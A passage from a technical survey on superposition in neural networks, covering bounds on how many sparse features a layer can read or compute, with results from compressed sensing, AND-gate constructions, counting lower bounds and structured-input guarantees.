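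### What the theorem gives at realistic sizes

The condition that μ be much smaller than 1/ln m is strong. In the example, with ε = 1%, the first term in the bracket is about 0.0065. A random code has a coherence of about 0.116, so the second term is about 0.019, the bracket is negative, and the theorem allows no active features. With a million random directions, the bracket becomes positive only above roughly 36,000 neurons. For an equiangular tight frame of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, if one exists, the theorem would allow an expected 16 active features.

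The bound is weak here because Bernstein's inequality uses only the largest overlap and the total variance, whereas almost all the overlaps in a random code are close to 1/64. The full distribution of overlaps gives a better estimate. For a typical random code and any λ, the chance that the centred interference in one readout exceeds 1/2 is at most about

exp(k(exp(λ²/2d) − 1) − λ/2).

With λ = 65, this allows an expected 19 active features at a total failure probability of 1%. The earlier figure of 26 assumed a fixed limit on the number of active features. Here the number varies, and inputs with unusually many active features account for much of the failure probability.

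A better threshold raises the limit further. With a threshold of 1/2, the readout has the same margin against false alarms as against misses, but nearly a million absent features could cause a false alarm and only k features could be missed. Li and colleagues calculate the effect for Gaussian codes under the uniform model. As m grows, a threshold of 1/2 requires a width of about 8k ln m, and the best common threshold requires about

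k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²,

which approaches 2k ln m when ln k is small compared with ln m. In the example, moving the threshold from 1/2 to about 0.61 raises the Gaussian estimate from 31 active features to about 46.

### Reading every pair of features

The main results of Li and colleagues concern the same pair readouts that their opponent attacks. Each readout tests whether two features are both on (a logical AND) by adding their readings and comparing the sum with a threshold, normally 3/2. There is one output for every pair, so a million features require about 5 × 10¹¹ outputs.

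With so many outputs, the meaning of success matters. We can require the expected number of wrong outputs to fall to zero as the sizes grow, or we can require the probability that all outputs are correct to rise to one. The first implies the second, because the probability of at least one error never exceeds the expected number of errors. The second does not imply the first. Together with the choice of threshold, this gives four required widths:

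| Requirement | Threshold at 3/2 | Best common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs tends to 0 | 16 k ln m | 4 k ln m |
| All outputs correct with probability tending to 1 | 8 k ln m | 2 k ln m |

These values hold when k and m/k both grow and ln k is small compared with ln m. If ln k and ln m are nearly equal, all four become 32 k ln k. The stated widths are sharp, meaning that in the limit a width larger by any fixed percentage is enough and a width smaller by any fixed percentage fails.

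All four follow from the distribution of the single-feature readings. Li and colleagues show that, once h is known, the readings of inactive features are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation of about σ = √(k/d). The readings of active features are close to 1, with errors also of about σ. With the threshold at 3/2, the critical pairs are the k(m − k) pairs with exactly one active feature, and interference must add less than 1/2 to each pair's sum.

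For one such pair, the errors of the two readings add up to a Gaussian with variance 2σ², and this sum exceeds 1/2 with probability about exp(−d/16k). The expected number of failures is therefore about km exp(−d/16k). This vanishes once d exceeds 16k ln(km), which is close to 16k ln m when ln k is small compared with ln m.

For all outputs to be correct, only the worst pair matters. The largest of n independent Gaussian numbers is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The worst pair combines the active feature with the highest reading, which is too high by σ√(2 ln k), and the inactive feature with the highest reading, which is too high by σ√(2 ln m). Their sum stays below 1/2 if

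d > 4k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))²,

or about 8k ln m.

The best threshold lies closer to 2. Only about k²/2 pairs have both features on, so few outputs could miss a true AND. Far more could give a false alarm, so most of the margin can go to them. Moving the threshold towards 2 raises their margin from 1/2 towards 1. The required width is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it falls by a factor approaching four.

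In simulations with k = 1,024, m = 1,024⁴ (about 10¹²) and a width of 369,072, a threshold computed from k, m and d alone made every output correct in 3,984 of 4,096 draws, while a threshold of 3/2 did so in only 2. Because the required width grows with ln m, a layer that can handle m features with the best threshold can handle only about the fourth root of m at the same width with a threshold of 3/2.

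The formulas give the width at the centre of a gradual transition, so a safe design needs more width. With the adjusted threshold, all outputs were correct in only about 15% of draws at the finite-size version of this width. Li and colleagues calculate that, for k = 1,024 and m = 1,024⁴, a 99% success rate requires 1.54 times that width.

Any active features in the layer that these outputs never read also interfere. If those features have independent random directions and make up three quarters of all active features, the required widths quadruple.

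### Errors that come together

When d = 12k ln m, halfway between the two limits for a threshold of 3/2, the probability of any error in a draw falls to zero, but the expected number of errors grows without limit because the outputs share readings. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly than powers of m, the chance that a given active feature's reading is too high by 1/4 is m^(−3/8). In every draw, about m^(5/8) inactive features also have readings that are too high by 1/4. An active feature with such an error therefore produces about m^(5/8) false ANDs, one with each of these inactive features. The average number of errors per draw is thus at least of order k × m^(−3/8) × m^(5/8) = k × m^(1/4).

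Li and colleagues confirm this explanation by changing which pairs the network reads. If no two outputs share a feature, the two requirements lead to the same width. In a family where each active feature has a separate set of inactive partners, sharing lowers the required width only when each set has more than k members.

The most extreme simulation used k = 1,024 and m = 1,024⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10¹⁹² features. No computer could store such a code, so Li and colleagues drew only the largest and smallest readings from their exact distribution. These readings determine whether all the outputs are correct. They set the threshold at 3/2 and the width at about 6.6 million, 1.5 times the width at which a third of draws succeed. Every output was correct in all 4,096 draws, but the expected number of wrong outputs per draw, calculated by numerical integration, was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

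The two results are compatible. After 4,096 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,400, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a failing draw would have to contain more than 10²² errors to produce the calculated average, and at a lower rate it would have to contain even more.

These sizes serve only to test the theory, but the same problem appears at smaller ones. With 1,024⁴ features and the adjusted threshold, averaging over 4,096 draws gave an estimate of 0.063 expected errors, with a standard error of 0.011, but the exact value was 0.327. The sample missed most of the rare draws that dominate the average, which also made its standard error far too small.

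An average over outputs can also mislead in the opposite direction and make a network that usually fails look almost perfect. Li and colleagues prove that the expected fraction of wrong outputs tends to zero whenever d/k grows, however many features there are. The requirement doesn't include the logarithm of m because almost all pairs have no active feature, and their outputs are very unlikely to be wrong. At the centre of the transition for 1,024⁴ features, at least one output was wrong in 85% of draws, while the expected fraction of wrong outputs was 7 × 10⁻²².

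A low average error therefore does not show that a layer reads all its features correctly on a typical input. Showing that requires measuring the share of inputs on which every output is correct. Li and colleagues also recommend recording how close the worst output comes to its threshold on each input, which shows how narrowly the layer succeeded even if no input fails.

### Older results for fixed codes

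Researchers in signal processing found limits of order d/log m well before the work on superposition. They studied the one-step readout, which they called one-step thresholding, and compared the absolute value of each reading with the threshold. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) explains that a code's coherence and average coherence ν determine its performance when the active set is random. To compute ν, one averages each direction's inner products with all the others and takes the largest of these averages in absolute value.

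In the on/off model, if k active features are chosen at random, the expected interference in the readout of an absent feature is at most kν, where ν is the average coherence. Ivanitskiy and colleagues can remove this expected interference with the bias because every active feature has the value 1. In *Two are better than one*, Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon (2011) allow active features to have arbitrary values, so no fixed bias would work, and they require ν to be small instead. They measured a coherence of about 0.2 and an average coherence of about 0.0006 in 30 random codes with 50,000 directions in 700 dimensions.

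Their theorem applies to a fixed code and a uniformly random active set, and requires μ ≤ 1/(164 ln m) and ν ≤ μ/√d. If the code is also nearly tight, k can be of order d/log m. With probability at least 1 − 10/m, one-step thresholding then reports no absent features and finds every active feature whose value is large enough to distinguish from noise and interference. Ivanitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that their own proof is similar.

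Because of its constants, this result is informative only about growth rates. For a million features, the coherence would have to be below 0.00044, which requires at least 837,000 neurons by the Welch–Rankin bound. Bajwa and colleagues note that the constant 164 is far from the best possible.

Candès and Plan (2008), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ₁ minimization*, proved a guarantee of the same order for a more powerful decoder, the lasso. It chooses the input that minimises the squared error in reproducing h plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the input's entries. They assume a fixed code with coherence below a constant divided by ln m, a uniformly random active set, and random signs for the active features. For a nearly tight code, the lasso then finds the exact active set with high probability for k up to order d/log m, provided the active values are large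 enough relative to the noise. The random signs make the interference average out to zero. On/off features all have the same sign, so this theorem does not cover them directly.

Candès and Plan also show that no such theorem can hold for every input to every low-coherence code. The directions in their example are spikes, each on a single neuron, and sine and cosine waves across all the neurons. The coherence is only √(2/d). With d = 256, a state in which all neurons have the value 1 is a combination of just 24 directions, 16 spikes and 8 waves. The lasso wrongly uses all 256 spikes instead, because it penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 256 for the spikes and about 430 for the sparse combination. This failure occurs at k = 1.5√d, and guarantees based on coherence alone also stop applying at order √d.

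A second example shows that high coherence can still cause failures when inputs are random. Candès and Plan arrange d directions in d/2 nearly parallel pairs and switch on about 2√d features at random, with random signs. If both features in a pair are on with opposite signs, their contributions nearly cancel in the inner products that the lasso relies on, so it can miss both, however large their values. Any given pair is rarely on, but there are enough pairs that the chance of at least one being on with opposite signs approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

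Donoho and Tanner precisely located the limits of noiseless ℓ₁ minimisation for random codes by treating the problem geometrically. Inputs whose entries have absolute values summing to 1 form the surface of a polytope, and each combination of an active set and signs corresponds to one of its faces. The code projects this polytope into d dimensions. ℓ₁ minimisation recovers all the inputs on a face if that face stays on the surface of the projection, and fails on some of them if it ends up inside.

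*Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* distinguishes a weak threshold, below which a typical face survives the projection, from a strong threshold, below which every face does. The weak threshold corresponds to a random-input guarantee and the strong one to an every-input guarantee. For ℓ₁ minimisation, the widths required for the two guarantees differ only by a constant factor.

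The weak threshold seems to depend little on the Gaussian assumption. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009) reports millions of random trials in which several other kinds of random matrix, including some whose entries are far from independent, had the same thresholds. Li and colleagues prove part of a similar result for the pairwise outputs. With a threshold of 3/2, the chance that one output fails falls like exp(−d/16k) for a wide class of codes with independent entries. It remains open whether the width needed for all outputs to be correct is also the same for such codes, or for codes that a network has learned.

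On random inputs, more powerful decoders can have surprisingly little advantage. Li and colleagues compare ℓ₁ minimisation with a one-step readout that uses the best threshold. ℓ₁ minimisation recovers a typical nonnegative input from a width of about 2k ln(m/k). When ln k is small compared with ln m, both methods need a width of about 2k ln m, so reading each feature with a single neuron works almost as well as searching over all possible inputs. ℓ₁ minimisation has a larger advantage when k is a larger share of m, or when the guarantee must cover every input.

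## Proofs about computing with superposed features

The theorems so far concern reading stored features. A network also has to compute new features from old ones and store the results in a layer of limited width. Researchers study this problem with Boolean circuits, in which every layer has m logic gates and each gate combines at most two features from the previous layer. They ask how narrow a network can be while still computing all the gates when few features are on.

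Most of the work concerns AND gates, because any other gate on two features is a linear combination of the features, their AND and a constant. For example, the exclusive OR of two features is xᵢ + xⱼ − 2(xᵢ ∧ xⱼ), where ∧ stands for AND. A linear readout can approximate an AND, since (xᵢ + xⱼ)/2 − 1/4 is within 1/4 of the correct value on every input. But if we add these approximations for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4), the total depends only on how many of the four features are on, not on how they are paired. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires every reading to lie within a small error ε of 0 or 1.

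### Every AND in one layer

Their simplest construction starts from inputs that are not superposed, with one input neuron per feature. Each neuron in the next layer connects to each feature with probability p, using weight 1, and has a bias of −1. After the ReLU, the neuron's output is the number of its connected features that are on, minus one, or zero if none are on. The readout for xᵢ ∧ xⱼ is the average output of the neurons that connect to both i and j.

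Suppose k features are on.

- If both i and j are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. Any other active feature connects to a fraction p of them and adds 1 there, so the average is about 1 + (k − 2)p.
- If only i is on, a neuron fires only if it also connects to another active feature. The average is about (k − 1)p, and it should be 0.
- If both are off, a neuron needs two other active features to fire, so the average is only of order k²p².

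A small p therefore keeps the error low, but it leaves fewer neurons to average over, since each pair shares about p²d of them. Hänni and colleagues set p = ln²m/√d, which gives each pair about ln⁴m shared neurons. For a fixed k, the width then only has to grow like a power of ln m, divided by ε², even though there are m(m − 1)/2 ANDs to read.

That choice of p suits the limit of very many features. With a million features, it gives a p above 1 unless the layer has more than 36,000 neurons. At this size, p = 1/4 works better if at most two features are active and an AND counts as true when its reading exceeds 1/2. A true AND then has a reading of exactly 1. A false alarm for the pair (i, j) requires some third feature to connect to at least half of the neurons that i and j share. By a Chernoff bound, this happens for a given pair and third feature with probability at most exp(−0.00837d).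 There are 5 × 10¹⁷ such combinations, so with d = 5,500 the bounds on their failure probabilities add up to about 0.5%. Almost every random draw of the connections to 5,500 neurons therefore makes all half a trillion ANDs readable on every input with at most two active features.

Most of the results of Hänni and colleagues are fixed-set guarantees, in which the network's weights are random. The probability of failure is negligible, meaning it falls faster than any power of 1/m. If k is constant, there are at most about mᵏ inputs, so the sum of the failure probabilities is still negligible, and a single network works for all the inputs. Hänni and colleagues note that the argument extends to k equal to a power of ln m. For larger k, only the weaker, fixed-set guarantee remains.

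Hänni and colleagues also show that all the ANDs can be read from a layer with independent Gaussian weights and no bias, which is similar to a network before training. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from i and j have the same sign and subtracts the others. The required width is again of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. So being able to read an AND from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it.

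### Error correction between layers

When the input features are themselves superposed, every reading includes interference. For fixed k, Hänni and colleagues prove that a single Gaussian layer of width d makes all the ANDs of m superposed features readable with an error of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, even if m is a large fixed power of d. The states h must have nearly equal lengths, which two additional layers can arrange. The error can grow over repeated layers because, in their bound, each layer can multiply the incoming error by about √k. With k = 4, ten layers could multiply it by about 1,000.

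Their solution is to insert a layer that reads the m features the circuit needs and writes them in a new, cleaner code. It assigns each feature a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign at each. Every neuron adds up the readings of the features assigned to it, with their signs, and rounds the sum to the nearest integer between −2 and 2. Rounding needs only a few ReLUs. The function

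3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

is 0 below x = 1/3 and 1 above x = 2/3, and shifted copies of it form a staircase. If every sum is within 1/3 of the correct integer, rounding removes the incoming noise completely.

**Interference errors** occur when the noise is too large to round away. Each neuron serves about m/√(dk) features. Nearly all of them are off, but each reading can still be wrong by up to ε. Because the signs are random, these errors add up to about ε times the square root of m/√(dk). For fixed k and ε near 1/√d, the total stays below 1/3 if m is at most of order d^1.5, again up to logarithmic factors.

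**Collision errors** occur when active features share neurons. On average, one feature shares about one of its √(d/k) neurons with all the other active features combined. One wrong value in an average over these neurons gives an error of about √(k/d). Collisions among three or more active features can also push a sum beyond ±2, where rounding cuts it off, but these are rare if k³ is much smaller than d. If rounding succeeds, the error after this layer is therefore about √(k/d), regardless of the incoming error.

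A network of width about m^(2/3)k² can emulate a circuit with m gates per layer by alternating AND layers with correction layers. For fixed k, a network of width d can therefore emulate a circuit of width about d^1.5. With d = 4,096, that would be 262,144 gates per layer before constants and logarithms. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit, whose depth can be any polynomial in m. The theorem covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that leave at most k gates on in every layer of the circuit. Some of the proofs in the appendix are only sketches.

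The proof works for many layers because of the order in which choices are made. The circuit and the input together determine which gates should be on at every level, regardless of the weights. The noise does depend on the earlier weights, but the correction layer tolerates any pattern of small reading errors as long as the designer draws the layer's signs independently of that pattern. Hänni and colleagues point to weak evidence of a similar mechanism in the language model GPT-2 small, whose output barely changes when researchers slightly alter its activations.

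### Exact gates with fewer neurons

Adler and Shavit (2024) reduce the exponent from 2/3 to 1/2 in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Their network computes any chosen list of m′ ANDs with a width of order √m′ ln m′ and a constant number of layers. Its outputs are exactly right on every input with at most two active features.

They store each feature on a random set of about ln m neurons, all with weight 1, and read it by averaging over the same neurons. Two such sets rarely share a neuron, so the readings for most absent features are exactly 0. In Hänni and colleagues' correction layer, by contrast, all m readings can contain a little noise.

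The simplest application is a layer that only rearranges features. Each neuron of the new code collects readings from about m ln m/d features. Of these, a fraction of about ln²m/d are wrongly nonzero, with a size of about 1/ln m. The noise in each neuron is therefore of order

(m ln m/d) × (ln²m/d) × (1/ln m) = m ln²m/d².

The interference stays below 1/4 if d is a large enough multiple of √m ln m, and two ReLU steps then turn every value into an exact 0 or 1. This bound does not rely on positive and negative errors cancelling. The network does not need to hold m separate readings, because the matrix that reads the features and the matrix that writes them multiply into a single d × d matrix.

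To compute ANDs, Adler and Shavit give each gate a channel, which is a random set of about ln m′ neurons. Each of the gate's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the channel when it is on, and a bias of −1 leaves a positive value only if both are on. They report that later work found such channels in small trained networks.

Features that feed many gates make the construction difficult. Adler and Shavit call the number of gates a feature feeds its influence. A feature that feeds m′^(1/4) gates writes to about m′^(1/4) ln m′ neurons. Two such features share about ln m′ neurons by chance, roughly as many as a real channel has, and the later averaging can tolerate this much overlap. At higher influence, chance overlaps become too frequent. The construction therefore gives each higher-influence feature a single random set of neurons and uses the overlap between two features' sets as their channel.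 There is room for this because only a limited number of features can each feed many of the m′ gates.

Features that feed more than √m′ gates need one more mechanism. When two of them are active together, they cause too much noise in the gates that pair them with less influential features, so a special neuron switches all of those gates off. This is harmless if no other feature is active, since those gates should all be off anyway, but a third active feature might require one of them to be on.

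Adler and Shavit handle k active features by making many pairs of copies of the network and randomly assigning each feature to one copy in each pair. In any one pair, the probability that two given active features share a copy without the other k − 2 is 1/2^(k−1). For this to happen in at least one pair of copies for every two features in every possible active set, they need on the order of k × 2ᵏ × ln m copies, and the width grows by the same factor. For k = 26, k × 2ᵏ is about 1.7 billion. The exponential growth comes from the special neuron. Most other parts of the construction work for any constant number of active features, so this growth does not show that interference requires exponential width.

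This construction uses randomness only to choose the weights. The builder then tests every pair of active features and redraws the weights if any output is wrong, so the guarantee for the finished network covers every input. For a million features, each check takes half a trillion tests, and the number rises steeply with k.

### A limit from counting functions

Adler and Shavit also prove that no network can do much better. There are m′! ways to assign m′ different ANDs to m′ output positions. If one architecture must be able to compute any of these assignments, depending on its weights, each assignment needs different weights. For almost all assignments, describing the weights therefore takes at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′.

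A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per weight holds about 268 million bits, enough for about 12 million gates. More generally, a network with a constant number of square weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight must have width at least of order √(m′ log m′). The construction's width exceeds this bound by a factor of only about √(log m′).

The proof does not use feature directions, overlaps or noise. It applies to any activation function and any decoder, and to systems that are not neural networks. A more favourable distribution of interference cannot weaken it, because it concerns how much information the weights must hold to specify the function.

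The limit also applies to networks that make mistakes. Suppose a network may be wrong on 10% of a set of test inputs. Adler and Shavit select assignments such that any two differ on more than 20% of that set. No network can compute two of them with at most 10% error, so each still needs its own weights. There are at least (0.8m′)! such assignments, and the logarithm of this number is still of order m′ log m′. The argument works for any error rate below one half.

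The choice of test inputs matters here. Adler and Shavit use m′ inputs, each with exactly two active features that turn on one of the gates. If we instead drew two of a million features uniformly, a network with 12 million gates would have an active output for only about one in 40,000 inputs. A network that always output zero would then be right more than 99.99% of the time and would need no information about the gates.

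The counting limit applies when the network itself must select the gates and place their results in a narrow layer for further use. It does not conflict with the 5,500 neurons that made half a trillion ANDs readable. The list of all possible ANDs is fixed, so that layer stores no information about which ones to compute. That information is in the half trillion readout vectors, which do not count towards the layer's width.

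Some of the required information specifies the order of the outputs. If the order does not matter, the network must still encode which m′ pairs it computes. For 12 million pairs from a million features, this takes at least 15 bits per gate, compared with 22 when the order matters. If errors are also allowed, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of bits must grow in proportion to m′. All these results hold for almost every function in a large family, but a particular trained network may compute a function with a much shorter description.

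### Packing small networks into a large one

We can apply the same ideas to units larger than gates. Suppose a network of width d must run T small networks, each with q neurons per layer and the same number of layers, and at most z of them are active at once. We assume d < Tq, so the small networks must share neurons.

Give each small neuron S copies in the large network, spread so that neurons from different small networks have at most one copy in common. To recover a small neuron's value, average its copies. If we divide the large layer into q blocks and place each small network's first neuron in the first block, its second in the second, and so on, corresponding neurons of two small networks share a copy with probability about S²q/d. A shared copy changes the average by 1/S of the other neuron's value. The mean-square error from one active network is therefore about

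(S²q/d) × (1/S²) = q/d,

relative to the squared size of its activity. The number of copies cancels out. With z active networks, an idle network receives a mean-square error of about zq/d.

From the second layer on, a larger error appears. The weights of idle networks remain in the large network. If an idle network shares a neuron with an active one, its own noise can pass through that neuron. There are almost T idle networks. Each has a mean-square error of about zq/d and passes on a fraction of about q/d, so together they disturb the active networks by

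zTq²/d².

Each further layer adds about as much again. For a fixed depth, typical errors stay small if T is well below d²/(zq²).

To cover every choice of active networks, we must bound the largest error instead of the typical one. There are about Tᶻ choices, so if we treat the errors as independent Gaussians, the largest squared error is about 2z ln T times the mean squared error. T can then be at most of order d²/(z²q²), up to a logarithmic factor. The number of copies S must also be well above z, because in the worst case an idle network may share a neuron with every active one.

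These limits are estimates, because errors on different inputs come from the same fixed weights and so are not independent. Solving them for z gives a maximum of about d²/(Tq²) active networks when limiting typical errors, and about the square root of that when limiting errors on every input, ignoring the logarithm. One-step readouts showed the same square-root relation, with limits near d and √d.

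The logarithm has a large effect at moderate sizes. With d = 4,096, q = 8 and z = 4, the typical error in the second layer becomes as large as the signal at about 65,000 small networks, but the largest error does so at about 1,200. If each small network had its own neurons, 512 would fit.

The table compares the assumptions behind the constructions and the lower bound. Widths and capacities omit constants, and some omit logarithms.

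| Result | What is random | Inputs covered | Active at once | Error allowed | Width or capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ANDs in one layer, inputs not superposed | Each neuron's subset of features | Any input chosen before the draw; every input if k is constant | k features | Each reading within ε | Width: a power of ln m, divided by ε² |
| Deep circuit with correction layers | Weights of each layer | All but a negligible fraction; every input if k is constant | k features at every level | Each reading within ε | Width: m^(2/3)k² |
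| Exact computation of chosen ANDs | Weights, until a draw passes the check | Every input | 2 features; for k, the width grows by k × 2ᵏ × ln m | None | Width: √m′ ln m′ |
| Counting lower bound | Nothing | m′ inputs that each turn on one gate | 2 features | Wrong on any fixed fraction below 1/2 | Width: at least √(m′ ln m′) |
| Packed small networks, typical error | Placement of the copies | Typical choices of active networks | z networks | Small mean-square error | T: d²/(zq²) |
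| Packed small networks, largest error (estimate) | Placement of the copies | Every choice of active networks | z networks | Every error smaller than the signal | T: d²/(z²q²) |

### Why depth changes the problem

If each of L layers fails with probability at most δ, the whole network fails with probability at most Lδ, whether or not the failures are independent. With a 1% failure rate per layer and 80 layers, this bound is 80%. If the failures are independent, the actual probability is about 55%. Lowering the failure rate per layer only slightly reduces the number of features that can be active, because that number depends only on the logarithm of the failure probability. In the example of 4,096 neurons and a million features, keeping the whole network's failure probability below 1% over 80 layers lowers the fixed-set figure from 26 active features to 21.

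This sum is valid only if each layer's guarantee covers the inputs that layer receives. The single-layer thresholds of Li and colleagues assume a uniformly random active set, and the outputs of an AND layer do not have that distribution. If 26 of a million features are on and the layer computes every pairwise AND, 325 ANDs are on. Knowing that 1 ∧ 2 is on makes 1 ∧ 3 about 37,000 times as likely to be on. If 1 ∧ 2 and 2 ∧ 3 are both on, 1 ∧ 3 must be on too.

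A new random code for each layer solves this part of the problem, because a fixed-set guarantee holds regardless of how the previous layer produced the active set. But the number of active features still grows. A second layer of all possible ANDs would turn 325 active features into 52,650, so the deep constructions require few gates to be on at every level of the circuit. In the model of Li and colleagues, every gate also has its own readout unit, and the width d is only that of the vector those units read, so stacking such layers does not produce a network of width d.

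The correlations are more harmful if a network passes on the outputs of an AND layer without re-encoding them. In the random-subset construction, the pattern for each AND is a set of neurons with positive activity, so the overlap between two patterns is never negative. ANDs that share a feature overlap more than others and also tend to be active together. Their interference then grows in proportion to the number of active ANDs instead of its square root. A bias can subtract the average overlap but not the excess between ANDs with a common feature. The circuit therefore produces same-sign interference even when no adversary chooses the input. The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues avoids this by using random signs to write the features in a new code whose overlaps can cancel.

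Noise buildup also depends on what happens between layers. In the packed network, if idle networks passed on their noise, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Tq/d) per layer. For the 1,200 small networks in the earlier example, that is about 1.5 per layer, or more than 60 over ten layers. If idle networks suppress small inputs, as the estimates above assume, the mean-square error grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Adler and Shavit prevent any growth by restoring exact zeros and ones after each layer.

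Rounding helps only while the noise stays within its margin. Beyond that, a reading can be rounded to the wrong value, a full 0 or 1 that later layers cannot distinguish from a correct one. The results of Li and colleagues on shared readings showed that one active feature with too high a reading can also turn on many false ANDs at once. The next layer would then receive far more than k active features, and its guarantee would no longer apply.

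## Proofs for inputs with structure

In a circuit, the wiring determines which gates can be on together. Features of natural inputs also restrict one another. For example, a text that mentions poodles mentions dogs, and a sentence in French is rarely also in Japanese. An every-input guarantee must cover combinations that never occur, while the random-input theorems for fixed codes assume that features combine freely. If we know something about which features occur together, we can prove guarantees between these two extremes.

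### When only some active sets occur

Suppose that only N different active sets ever occur, each with at most k features, and that the designer draws random directions without looking at the list. For a single set, the tail bound for random directions limits the probability that any readout fails to 2m exp(−d/8k). Adding up over the list gives 2mN exp(−d/8k), which is at most δ if

d ≥ 8k ln(2mN/δ).

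With probability at least 1 − δ, the code then reads all m features correctly on every set in the list. The proof does not use how often each set occurs or how the features are correlated, so it holds even if some features always occur together.

The limit on k falls only slowly as the list gets longer, because the list's length N appears inside a logarithm. In the example with 4,096 neurons, a million features and δ = 1%, the condition becomes k ≤ 512/ln(2 × 10⁸ × N).

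| Active sets that can occur | Number of sets N | Active features k |
|---|---|---|
| One set | 1 | 26 |
| A list of a million | 10⁶ | 15 |
| A list of a trillion | 10¹² | 10 |
| Up to two blocks of five features | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10 |
| Connected parts of a binary tree, from the root down | 3.7 × 10⁶ | 14 |
| All sets of up to five features | 8 × 10²⁷ | 5 |

In the row for blocks, the million features form 200,000 blocks of five, and all the features in a block are on or off together. In the row for trees, each feature has at most two more specific features below it, and a feature can be on only if the one above it is on. For example, the feature for poodles can be on only if the feature for dogs is on. The number of active sets with exactly k features is then a Catalan number, which is less than 4ᵏ.

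If every set of k features can occur, the bound gives the same quadratic width as the every-input guarantee. The width stays of order k log m if N is only a fixed power of m, because ln N is then a constant multiple of ln m.

The figure of 26 still applies to inputs drawn at random from a list of a trillion sets, but it allows errors on billions of them. The figure of 10 rules out every error on the list. Under the figure of 10, a code drawn without regard to an unlisted set of ten features also misreads that set with probability at most about 10⁻¹⁶.

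Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) prove a more general version in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*. They study systems that represent each symbol by a random vector and each set of symbols by the sum of its symbols' vectors. The inner product of two sums estimates how many symbols the two sets share. Random vectors satisfy the Johnson–Lindenstrauss property, so for any given pair of sets, the estimate is usually within ε√(ab) of the correct number, where a and b are the sizes of the sets. If ε is slightly below 1/(2√(ab)), the error is under 1/2 and rounding gives the exact number. The required width is proportional to 1/ε², so for M given pairs with ab ≤ P, a width of order P log(M/δ) is enough.

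Reading feature i is the case in which one of the two sets contains only i. This case has mN pairs with P = k, which gives the bound above up to its constant. When both active sets have k features, P = k², so a network that measures the overlap of two states by their inner product needs width quadratic in k, even for pairs fixed in advance.

Borobia and colleagues state a theorem of this kind for random codes and a single active set drawn uniformly at random. Applying it to a particular trained code would require further assumptions about the code's overlaps, which they decline to make, so they measure the code's recovery rate instead.

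### How compressed sensing uses structure

With a one-step readout, the width depends on k multiplied by ln N. More powerful decoders need only the sum of the two. Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, start from a theorem of Blumensath and Davies about signals whose active set comes from a list of N sets of size k. A random code changes the squared length of every such signal by a fraction of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − exp(−t), if

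d ≥ (2/(cε²)) × (ln(2N) + k ln(12/ε) + t),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution of the code's entries. The first term pays for the number of sets. The second pays for the values that the k active features can take, which fill a k-dimensional space even when the active set is known. If all sets are allowed, the formula gives the usual width of order k log(m/k).

For the binary tree, ln N is less than 1.4k, so the width is of order k and no longer depends on the number of features. The one-step bound for the same tree is 8k(ln(2m/δ) + 1.4k), which still grows quadratically in k, but the quadratic term no longer has a factor of log m. When features are active in blocks of g, with b of n blocks active, the width also falls, from order gb log(n/b) to order gb + b log(n/b), because the decoder has to locate only the blocks, not each feature.

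These savings require a decoder that uses the structure. Baraniuk and colleagues modify CoSaMP, an iterative decoder that alternates between estimating the active set and fitting values to it. Each round computes the inner products of all directions with the part of h not yet explained and finds the allowed signal that best matches them. It then adds that signal's features to the current estimate of the active set, fits values by least squares, and keeps the best allowed signal of size k. Ordinary CoSaMP keeps the largest entries whether or not they form an allowed set.

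If the code preserves the squared lengths of sums of four allowed signals to within 10%, the error after r rounds is at most 2⁻ʳ times the length of the signal plus 15 times the length of the noise. *Signal Recovery in Unions of Subspaces with Applications to Compressive Imaging* (2012) instead derives widths for a convex decoder, the latent group lasso, when the active set is a union of known groups.

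Baraniuk and colleagues also analyze signals that do not fit the assumed structure. A small departure adds an error proportional to the part of the signal that does not fit. For arbitrary signals, the width must return to order k log(m/k), and the decoder then recovers a signal only as well as the nearest structured signal approximates it. A one-step readout needs no such model because it treats each feature the same way whatever the list, so the list matters only for the proof.

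### Dependent features and a fixed code

All the bounds for lists assume that the designer draws the code without regard to the list. For a code that is already fixed, we need to know how its overlaps combine with the statistics of the inputs.

Fix a readout for feature i and write aⱼ for ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, its overlap with feature j. Let pⱼ be the fraction of inputs on which feature j is on, and pⱼₗ the fraction on which j and l are both on. The interference is the sum of aⱼxⱼ over the other features. Its average is

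Σ aⱼpⱼ,

and its variance is

Σ aⱼ² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + Σ aⱼaₗ(pⱼₗ − pⱼpₗ),

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features j and l, excluding i. A bias can subtract the average, as before. The bracket in the second sum is the covariance of features j and l. Independence makes every such covariance zero, which is why only the first sum appears in the proof by Ivanitskiy and colleagues.

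Unequal frequencies are the milder departure from their model because they leave the second sum at zero, but they matter for older theorems that assume a uniformly random active set. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) extends such theorems to two distributions in which some features are more common than others. It analyses thresholding, orthogonal matching pursuit and ℓ₁ minimisation, and uses the frequencies to choose better readout directions.

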